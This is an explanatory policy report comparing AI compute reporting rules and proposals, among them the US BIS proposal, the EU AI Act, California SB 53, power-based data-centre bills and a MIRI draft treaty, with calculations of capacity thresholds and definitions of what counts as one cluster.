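# Reporting AI computing capacity: thresholds, later additions and capacity pooled across sites

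## What AI compute reporting is and which rules exist

AI compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority how much computing hardware one holds for artificial intelligence, or how much computation one uses for a model. The United States came closest to a general duty between October 2023 and January 2025, but it never finished the rule. As of December 2026, none of the laws compared below requires a company to report solely because it holds many AI chips. The laws in force in the European Union and California instead base reporting on the computation used for a single model or the electricity a data centre can draw.

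### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, and engineers rate a chip by how many operations it can perform per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common yardstick, can in theory perform 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers. Someone who holds "1,000 H100-equivalents" may own different chips whose combined speed matches that of 1,000 H100s. Capacity means the combined theoretical maximum speed of a set of chips, which real workloads don't reach.

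No single chip is fast enough to train a leading model, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. Because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, their owners connect them with very fast networks. A cluster is a set of machines that a rule counts as one unit, and drafters disagree about where one cluster ends and the next begins.

Capacity is the rate at which hardware can perform operations, while training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model, regardless of how long they took or what hardware performed them. Systems with very different capacities can therefore supply the same training compute. A thousand H100s running at their theoretical maximum for one day perform about 8.5 × 10²² operations. Ten H100s, with a hundredth of the capacity, perform the same number in a hundred days at their theoretical maximum.

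### Why a government would want to know

Outsiders may learn of a large training run only when the developer releases the model, but the hardware has to exist beforehand and is hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI much smarter than people. They think a halt can be verified because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier work needs thousands of them, and few companies make them. Mandatory reporting is one of their methods for finding existing chips, alongside supply-chain tracking, monitoring of power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and state intelligence.

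The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave different reasons in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that military suppliers, including makers of aircraft, satellites and security software, were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing the most capable models, planned to, or had the hardware to do it. Officials could then judge whether they had to stimulate development. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and well protected, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons. In its public announcement, BIS emphasized these latter concerns more and called the information "vital" for safety, resistance to cyberattack and limiting misuse.

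These aims require different information. A list of clusters shows an official who could train a large model, which partly answers the supply question, but not what anyone is training or how safely. BIS therefore planned to follow each notification with questions about the models.

### Capacity, training compute and power as triggers

A trigger is the quantity that brings a company under a reporting duty, and the choice of quantity decides who has to file.

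Under a capacity trigger, anyone who holds enough chips must report, whether or not they train anything. This includes a cloud company that rents out all its machines, and the duty applies before any tenant starts work. The weakness is that the company may know little about what its tenants do.

Under a rule triggered by training compute, the model's developer must report, even if it owns no chips. This puts the duty on the party that knows the model. The rule does not cover a company that has built a very large cluster but not yet used it, or one that uses its chips only for inference, which means running finished models.

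Electrical power is the easiest of the three to measure, and the building's operator has the duty to report it. But power is only a rough measure of computation. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so the amount of computing possible under a fixed power threshold keeps growing. A power threshold can also cover ordinary web servers, which can draw as much electricity as AI chips, unless the law applies only to AI facilities.

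One project can put different companies over different reporting thresholds. A developer that trains a model on rented chips may cross only the training threshold, while its cloud provider crosses the capacity and power thresholds.

### The United States, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups. The first was companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. These companies were to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of their safety tests. The second was any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale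 computing cluster. They were to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to demand information from industry to assess whether it can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

BIS used it on 26 January 2024 to issue a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This seems to be the only compulsory collection the government carried out under section 4.2. BIS described the recipients by their work on models, so a company with large clusters but no models of its own probably did not receive a survey.

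The BIS proposal followed on 11 September 2024, with a month for public comment. It would have turned the single survey into a duty to notify BIS every quarter, including of plans for the next six months. A training run above a set number of operations would have triggered the duty, as would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above a set capacity with a minimum network speed between its machines. The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The proposal covered universities and research centres.

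Despite that breadth, BIS estimated in the Federal Register that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Companies that had completed the January survey would have reported only what had changed since. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, called them "extremely sensitive", and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

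President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. BIS had not issued a final rule.

### Did BIS withdraw the proposal?

There is no known notice withdrawing the reporting proposal, and the indirect evidence is inconclusive. Federal agencies regularly publish an agenda of the rules they are working on. Commerce's spring 2025 agenda came out eight months after the revocation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the BIS entries, with the reporting proposal under the heading "Final Rule Stage". This could mean that BIS still planned to finish the rule, or that the proposal had been withdrawn. Agencies generally record a withdrawn proposal as completed, and the entries under "final" may include completed rules, since the list's introduction says it covers them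 but it has no separate heading for them.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, labels the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. AGORA collected the text in November 2024, before the change of president, so the label is weak evidence of the proposal's status after that. Readers who need a firm answer can check the department's 2026 agenda for the proposal's identifying number, RIN 0694-AJ55.

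The uncertainty changes nothing for companies, because a proposed rule is not binding, but it matters more for what a government could do next. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which BIS had relied on for the power to collect them. A later president could in principle reissue the instruction without a new statute, provided that Congress has kept the relevant part of the Act in force.

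### Export rules that require some reports

BIS issued two export-control rules in January 2025 that contain narrower reporting duties. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that could go to the middle tier. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the caps could rise for providers that met strict security standards and agreed to stringent reporting. The Trump administration has said it will repeal the rule, and BIS does not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury still advises exporters to check transactions against it, because it remains codified and legally in effect.

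The other rule appeared a day after the Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier, also a law firm, describes new licensing and reporting requirements connected with the factories that make advanced chips and the firms that package and test them. Export Compliance Daily adds that the reports concern certain higher-risk customers. BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency still considers comments. The reports might help officials trace where chips went, but they would not amount to an inventory, since the duty to report does not depend on holding a cluster.

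### Laws and bills with other triggers

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes the training compute threshold above which the Act presumes "systemic risk". This requirement has applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to determine which developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws covers a company that holds chips but trains no models.

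The EU's energy-efficiency law bases its reporting threshold on power and requires operators of all but small data centres to report energy and water figures to a European database. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a similar bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced on 8 June 2026. It would require annual environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and exceeds 50 megawatts. The bill covers inference as well as training. The 2024 version proposed only voluntary reporting and had no power threshold. H.R. 9183 went to two House committees, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January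 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new one, where their party will hold both chambers.

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025. The bill would bring data centres under cyber-security regulation according to their rated IT load, which is the electrical load for which the operator has designed the computing equipment. Operators would also have to identify themselves to a regulator. Whether these duties had begun by December 2026 is unconfirmed, so this report classes the measure as a proposal for now.

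| Rule or draft | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Model development; cluster capacity | Developers; cluster holders | US Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS survey, January 2024 | Selection by BIS | Model developers | BIS | One-off, carried out |
| BIS proposal, September 2024 | Training compute over 10²⁶ operations; cluster over 10²⁰ operations per second | US persons and organisations | BIS | Proposed, never final; no known withdrawal notice |
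| AI Diffusion Rule | Request for a higher chip cap | Providers in middle-tier countries | US government | Codified on Pillsbury's account; BIS does not enforce it |
| Interim chip due-diligence rule | Dealings with certain higher-risk customers | Companies in the chip supply chain | BIS | Interim final rule of January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute over 10²⁵ operations | Model developers | European Commission | In force |
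| California SB 53 | Training compute over 10²⁶ operations | Model developers | State emergency office; the public | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute over 10²⁶ operations | Large model developers | State financial-services department | Enacted; main duties from 1 January 2027 |
| EU data-centre energy reporting | Installed IT power of 500 kilowatts | Data-centre operators | European database | In force |
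| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | Power over 50 megawatts | AI data-centre operators | EPA | Bills, not enacted |
| UK cyber-resilience bill | Rated IT load | Data-centre operators | Regulator | Introduced November 2025; commencement unconfirmed |
| MIRI draft agreement | Training compute over 10²² operations; more than 16 H100-equivalents | Model developers; chip holders | Authorities of the treaty coalition | Researchers' draft; no government has adopted it |

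### Autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, no bill, rule or US–China commitment is known to have appeared that would require holders to report their clusters or chips, even though Congress was busy with AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviews many pending measures, and the disclosures it describes concern energy, water, emissions, safety incidents and security breaches. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed federal bill on advanced models, would require incident reports and independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither the firm's summary of the bill nor press accounts of a planned rewrite mention a hardware inventory.

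*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two export-control efforts, both concerning who may buy or use chips. One was a bipartisan attempt to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill after a scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive. The other was an interim Commerce rule of 16 November, aimed at Chinese developers who had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The closest thing to chip reporting that autumn was NVIDIA's announcement that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

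## Measuring capacity and setting the threshold

A holder can calculate its capacity by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the maximum operations per second of one such chip, then adding the results. BIS proposed a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, which takes about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues set the threshold in their draft treaty at more than 16 H100-equivalents, a capacity about 6,300 times smaller. The calculation is simple once a rule defines what counts as an operation, but BIS left part of that definition open.

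### What counts as an operation

Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and BIS told companies in the Federal Register to count it as two operations. A company that counted it as one would halve its reported capacity and could own 202,000 H100s before reaching the threshold.

BIS also excluded sparsity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and makers often advertise the higher speed that results. For NVIDIA's chips it is typically double the ordinary figure. The H100's 989 trillion operations per second leaves sparsity out and counts each multiply-accumulate as two, so it fits the BIS method:

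10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,100 chips

That figure is for 16-bit precision, meaning the chip uses 16 bits for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to multiply. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision, so about 50,500 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

A company needs fewer chips to reach the same computing capacity if the chips are newer. *AI data centers updates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, equates 58,300 of NVIDIA's B300 chips with 147,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per B300. The same dataset puts Google's TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100s. These ratios are enough for a rough conversion, though a company filing a report would use the chip maker's data sheet.

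| Chip | Precision | Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 50,500 |
| TPU v7 | 16-bit | 43,000 |
| B300 | 16-bit | 40,000 |
| B300 | 8-bit, if speed doubles as on the H100 | 20,000 |

### A threshold with no stated precision

BIS wrote only "integer or floating-point operations", which covers every row of the table. Meta's data centre at Los Lunas, New Mexico, would have been a hard case. Until late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is just under the threshold when measured on 16-bit numbers and nearly double the threshold on 8-bit numbers.

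BIS asked for the theoretical maximum "for AI training", which suggests the fastest format that developers actually train in. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training in their calculations and call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". On that reading, the 8-bit figure applies and the threshold is about 50,500 H100s. A company that trains only in 16 bits could still argue for the higher number.

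Leaving the precision open also means that the number of chips needed to reach the threshold can change. The B300 can work on 4-bit numbers too, and if developers learn to train large models that way, 10,000 chips or fewer would reach 10²⁰. Companies would then have to report because training methods had improved, even if their hardware hadn't changed. Some officials might welcome that, since the same machines would have become more useful, but nobody would have decided to extend the requirement.

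This problem largely doesn't affect training compute, because a given training run needs roughly the same number of multiplications in either format. They just finish sooner in the shorter one. To close a possible loophole, Scher and colleagues' draft still has developers report either the number of operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer using 8-bit numbers therefore can't count each operation as half, while one using 32-bit numbers has to count each as more than one.

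For capacity they use Total Processing Performance, which weights speed by the length of the numbers:

Total Processing Performance = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, without sparsity × bit length

An H100 performs 494.5 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the score is the same. BIS could have removed most of the ambiguity by setting its cluster threshold at 1.6 billion on this scale, which is 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. If a chip's speed doesn't double when the bit length halves, its score depends on the format, so a rule would also have to specify which format to use, perhaps the one with the highest score.

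The number 15,824 appears twice in the draft treaty with different meanings. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives the chip's Total Processing Performance, and multiplying it by 16 chips gives the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second.

Scher and colleagues also count a set of chips as over their threshold if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. They want to stop developers from splitting a forbidden training run among many small sets of chips, and a set's memory limits how much of a model it can hold. They consider most other properties of a chip less important than its speed.

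### From capacity to training compute

Capacity becomes training compute once the machines run for a while:

training compute = capacity × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that a real run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so utilisation is always below 100%.

A cluster exactly at the BIS threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds (11.6 days) to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the same proposal. At 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days. A company could therefore complete a reportable training run in the first month after building a reportable cluster, well within the six months of plans that BIS wanted each notification to cover.

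A smaller cluster of ten thousand H100s, a tenth of the cluster threshold, could also reach the training-run threshold in a little under ten months at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. The owner would not have to report the cluster, so BIS would learn of the project only through the duty to report training runs. If the owner rented the machines to a foreign developer outside the rule, BIS might not learn of the project at all.

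Sixteen H100s running at their maximum 16-bit speed perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Under the draft treaty, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²² operations and would forbid any above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get the same times for 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast and the lower utilisation halves that speed.

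### The case for 10²⁰

BIS took the capacity threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second from Executive Order 14110 and gave no calculation for it in the Federal Register. It defended the number by describing who would have to file. It expected zero to 15 companies, all "well-resourced technology companies", and on that basis certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. It also noted that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

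The price of the hardware limits how many organizations would have to report. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Los Lunas at $3.3 billion when the site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, so no university department or start-up would cross such a threshold by accident. With so few respondents, an agency can also send each one detailed questions and read the answers.

The low end of the estimate is harder to defend. BIS allowed for the possibility that nobody met either threshold, in which case the first quarter would have produced no reports. That would have been a poor start for a government that wanted to know how much computing hardware its industry had, although the reporting system would have been ready for the growth that followed.

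That growth came quickly. The table gives the latest figures for the operating sites whose capacity is listed in Epoch AI's log of changes between 19 October and 6 November 2026. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Site | Capacity, H100-equivalents | Power, megawatts | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Above 10²⁰ at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 | Yes |
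| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 | Yes |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 210 | 1,400 | Yes |
| Meta Aiken | 147,000 | 129 | 1,140 | Yes |
| Meta Los Lunas | 134,000 | 118 | 1,140 | Yes |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 | No |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 | 270 | No |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | 410 | No |

At least five sites exceed the 10²⁰ threshold, all of them in the United States, and Abilene exceeds it tenfold. Lake Mariner, Aiken and Los Lunas crossed it within eleven days. There may be more such sites, because the log leaves out any that did not change during the weeks it covers. If the threshold counted 8-bit operations, Horinger and Wuhu would probably exceed it too, but both are in China, where the BIS proposal would have applied only to US persons.

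This count isn't directly comparable to BIS's estimate, because BIS counted companies and Meta alone has two of the five sites. A site also may not be a single cluster, since BIS required a minimum network speed between the machines. Even so, the cluster threshold would now produce at least one report.

A high threshold for general models also gives officials little information about specialised ones. Executive Order 14110 set a training threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of the general figure, and BIS planned to handle those models in a separate survey. A cluster at the BIS threshold could perform 10²³ operations in 17 minutes, while sixteen H100s could do it in 73 days. Almost anyone able to train such a model would therefore fall far below the cluster threshold, and officials would have to find them some other way.

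### The case for 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training, so they worked backwards from the largest run they would tolerate. They set the prohibition at 10²⁴ operations because they expect models below that scale to be safe with current algorithms, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. The limit is strict, because DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They then looked for a number of chips that would make a secret run of 10²⁴ operations impractically slow; sixteen H100s would need two years.

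Scher and colleagues also wanted to avoid burdening hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The same chips can reach the 10²² monitoring threshold in a week, so an owner could break that rule without anyone knowing about the hardware. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

They did not set the threshold below 16 chips because small clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A threshold of 16 is therefore well inside the range where they doubt that a government could check the reports. They acknowledge this and suggest that the coalition might still have to lower the threshold to eight.

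One alternative in their commentary is closer to the BIS approach. Governments could start with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the BIS threshold at 16 bits, and give them ten days. Data centres above 10,000 would follow over the next thirty days. Inspectors would gain experience on the easy cases first, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

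A commenter on the draft objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need 1,981 years to match them. The commenter argued that the limit could be higher because those runs had not caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to produce a model as good as the current best.

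One of the drafters replied that the two sides were using different targets. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the commenter's figure. The drafter also thought the calculation should use 8-bit speeds, which halves the time a run takes. With both changes, 64 H100s would complete a prohibited run in six months, so 64 would be too high a limit under the treaty's own rules.

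The remaining disagreement is about algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would use up the commenter's tenfold allowance in about two years and the whole five-hundredfold gap in less than six. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms. If that restriction worked, a threshold of 64 might be safe enough. The drafters chose a lower threshold, which leaves some protection if the restriction partly fails. That seems sensible for a treaty meant to last decades, but it means many more people have to report.

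Sixteen H100-equivalents is also less hardware now than when the limit was set. Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16, which is within the limit, but one server with eight B300s totals about 20 and exceeds it. A university laboratory could therefore acquire a reporting duty by replacing two old servers with a single new one.

### Does computation measure risk?

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, objected to the BIS proposal on more basic grounds. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, it agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the AI industry but called computing power a poor measure of a model's risk. It argued that a model that took enormous computation may be harmless, while a more efficient but dangerous one may fall below the threshold. The Center wanted BIS to use performance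 instead, with thresholds that change as models improve. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had already drafted guidelines that assess models by what they can do.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They write that computational resources "are an available proxy". Performance can be tested only once there is a model, and by then the training run that a government wanted to know about is over.

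That answer works for advance notice of training, but it does not justify using a compute threshold to sort finished models by danger. The Center has the better argument on that point, and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency strengthens that argument over time, since a fixed training threshold will miss more and more capable models. Regulators could use computation to decide who must give notice and tests to decide what happens to the model afterwards.

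The objection mostly does not apply to clusters, because a cluster has no performance on dangerous tasks to measure. Its capacity does show whether its holder could train a large model. Improvements in algorithms change what a given capacity makes possible, which is a reason to revise the threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights, and volunteers who build a model together across several countries may have no clear answer. The thresholds make this less pressing than the Center suggested, because a group of volunteers is unlikely to control 100,000 H100s or pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations. It would be much more serious if the threshold were 16 H100-equivalents.

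### Megawatts as a substitute

A government could avoid the arguments about precision by counting electricity. According to Broadband Breakfast, a site can exceed the 50-megawatt threshold in H.R. 9183 by either its peak load or its rated capacity. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), uses the same test. Because rated capacity is enough, a building designed for 60 megawatts would qualify even with half its racks empty, provided it already ran AI equipment.

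The European threshold is a hundred times lower. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to all data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed information technology power demand, whether or not they do any AI work. Operators add up the nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer room, leaving out the cooling. If they can't determine that sum, they may report the maximum equipment load the building can support.

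A site's power draw is a poor guide to its computing capacity. Los Lunas and Ulanqab each draw 118 megawatts, but Los Lunas has 134,000 H100-equivalents and Ulanqab has 48,000. Across the eight sites in the table, 50 megawatts would supply from 13,000 to 70,000 H100-equivalents, and 500 kilowatts would supply roughly 130 to 700. Much of this spread comes from differences between chips. The Huawei sites rely largely on Huawei's Ascend processors, which do less computation per watt than the B300 or the TPU v7.

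With today's equipment, a 50-megawatt threshold would still cover every site in the table that exceeds 10²⁰. The most efficient of them, Lake Mariner, would need about 72 megawatts to reach that capacity. Once sites are 45% more efficient than Lake Mariner, a company could fit a cluster above the BIS threshold into a data centre below 50 megawatts.

Power has one large advantage as a measure, which is that outsiders can estimate it. On 6 November Epoch AI revised its account of the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site and cut the estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the site's power changed only from 199 to 197 megawatts. An inspector who suspected a false report could probably check the power from outside the site, but would need to know which chips were installed to check the capacity.

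Other American bills set power thresholds for purposes unrelated to counting chips. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 20 megawatts, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September 2026, sets it at 100. A proposed ban on new AI data centres also considers equipment. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it would cover a facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as any facility used for AI at scale. A reporting law could use the same equipment test to exclude ordinary web hosting, although many conventional supercomputers also use liquid cooling.

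### Who may change the number

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, and the drafters expect to move theirs in opposite directions. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit the number of additional companies covered as the industry grew, which evidently meant a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues expect to need a lower one if algorithms improve. With the threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after the next to keep the same control over capabilities. They want to restrict research partly because continued cuts would lead to monitoring ordinary consumers' computers.

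Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the American thresholds, and BIS promised to do so "as appropriate", but the instruction lapsed with the order. BIS had put the thresholds in the text of the proposed regulation, so changing them after a final rule would probably have required another round of rulemaking and taken months.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes. The head of its technical body could change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

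The American environmental bills include a 50-megawatt threshold in their definition of an AI data centre. The U.S. Senate version lets the EPA decide how operators calculate and report their impacts but not change this threshold, so Congress would have to amend the law. The European threshold of 500 kilowatts is similarly hard to change because it also appears in the underlying energy-efficiency directive, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted. The European Commission can amend its own regulation on what operators report. By March 2026 it had drafted an amendment, the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), but had not yet adopted it.

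## Deciding which machines count as one cluster

A holder can't compare its capacity with a threshold until it knows which machines to add together. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in one town and 60,000 in another, connected by a fibre link that carries 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Each site can perform 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is below the BIS threshold of 10²⁰, but the two together can perform 1.2 × 10²⁰. Each site exceeds the threshold by itself on 8-bit numbers. If the 16-bit figure applies, the company has to report only when the two sites count as one cluster.

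Drafters can count machines as one cluster if the machines are in the same place, share a fast network, have the same owner or work on the same task. Most texts combine some of these tests. The choice matters especially because holders may split their capacity to stay below a threshold. Lawmakers have had to make a similar choice in chemical-hazard law about connected vessels and plants that share a site.

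### Machines in the same place

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used a narrow test. It covered a cluster only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a combined maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. This definition was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce wrote another.

A location test is easy to apply and to check, because the company knows its own buildings and an inspector can visit the address in the report. But the test would not count the machines in the example's two towns as one cluster, however fast the link between them. Used alone, it can also be too broad, since one building may house the machines of a dozen unrelated tenants. The network condition in the order would have prevented most of those machines from being counted together.

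The order didn't define what counts as a single data centre, and large AI sites often consist of several buildings. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) came closer, defining a data centre as a facility or "facilities" that house a networked computer system of several racks. Under that definition, a whole campus could count as one data centre.

The environmental bills in Congress go a little further. S. 4727 adds up facilities on "a single site or on contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if together they exceed 50 megawatts. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that bill and H.R. 9183 as one act, so the "connected group" in press accounts of the House bill is probably a paraphrase of the same words. "Otherwise connected" could refer to a fibre cable, a power line or a road. But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list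 in light of the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both mean physically close, so the two towns would probably count separately. That makes sense for an environmental law, since distant sites usually affect different water supplies and neighbourhoods.

Another bill uses the electricity connection as the boundary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), H.R. 8033, would make data centres pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. It counts facilities "behind a single point of interconnection" together if their combined peak demand exceeds 50 megawatts and most of them mainly contain computing equipment. Officials could check this easily because utilities already know which buildings share a connection. But the rule could split a tightly linked cluster whose halls have separate connections, or group buildings that have no data link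 between them.

### Machines on a fast network

BIS dropped the single-site condition in September 2024. Its rule text in the Federal Register covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same set, even without a cable from A to C. The rule needs this wording to cover large clusters because their servers connect through switches.

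The new definition required faster connections but was less strict about where the machines were. BIS gave no reason for choosing 300 Gbit/s, which current AI servers easily exceed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an NVIDIA rack with 72 chips and 72 external network ports, each carrying 400 Gbit/s. BIS also didn't say whether to measure the speed of one cable, all the cables of one machine or the total between two buildings.

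The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is clearer about this. Chips count as networked if the total bandwidth between all separate servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s. This is a low threshold, since three ordinary 10 Gbit/s links between servers would exceed it.

A network test counts machines that could work together, whoever owns them. In a public cloud it can count too many, because thousands of customers may use the same fast network without exchanging data. It also misses machines that work together over slower links.

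### Machines with the same owner

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS does not enforce, added up purchases by corporate group. One of its exceptions let exporters send a limited number of chips to most countries without a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce set the limit at 26.9 million units of Total Processing Performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s, for each "ultimate consignee", which it defined as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips. Subsidiaries of one parent therefore shared a single allowance, no matter which exporters sold the chips or which intermediaries handled them. The buyer had to certify that it had not reached the limit and notify BIS when it did.

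Another exception in the same rule, for the United States and 18 close partners, also used the term "ultimate consignee" but defined it as the entity that owns the chips, without mentioning a parent. The exporter had to send BIS the buyer's certification only if the buyer was receiving about 16,000 H100s' worth of processing performance. It is unclear from the text whether affiliates count together toward that threshold. A reporting rule would need to use one definition of the term throughout.

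The yearly allowance also counted purchases rather than holdings, so a corporate group that used all of it for five years would own 8,500 H100s and still be within the limit. That is acceptable in a rule meant to slow the flow of chips to a country, but a rule meant to find large holdings has to count every chip the group still has.

Counting by ownership includes chips that a group has spread over many sites, even sites with no link between them. Common ownership alone is weak evidence of whether the machines could train a model together, and counting by it misses pooled machines that belong to different companies. The *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* from Senator Markey's office limits the first problem by adding up facilities "with the same owner in the same utility area".

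### Machines at work on the same task

Of these texts, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a cluster partly by how people use the machines. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between them exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the executive order required both a single site and a fast network. One of the treaty's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, with no mention of a cable between them.

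Joint use comes closest to what a government wants to know but is the hardest to establish. A company still building a cluster may not know what it will run there next year. A cloud provider's machines may all work for one customer one day and for forty the next, so a report based on use could be wrong within a day. An inspector would also have trouble checking from outside the building how the machines are being used.

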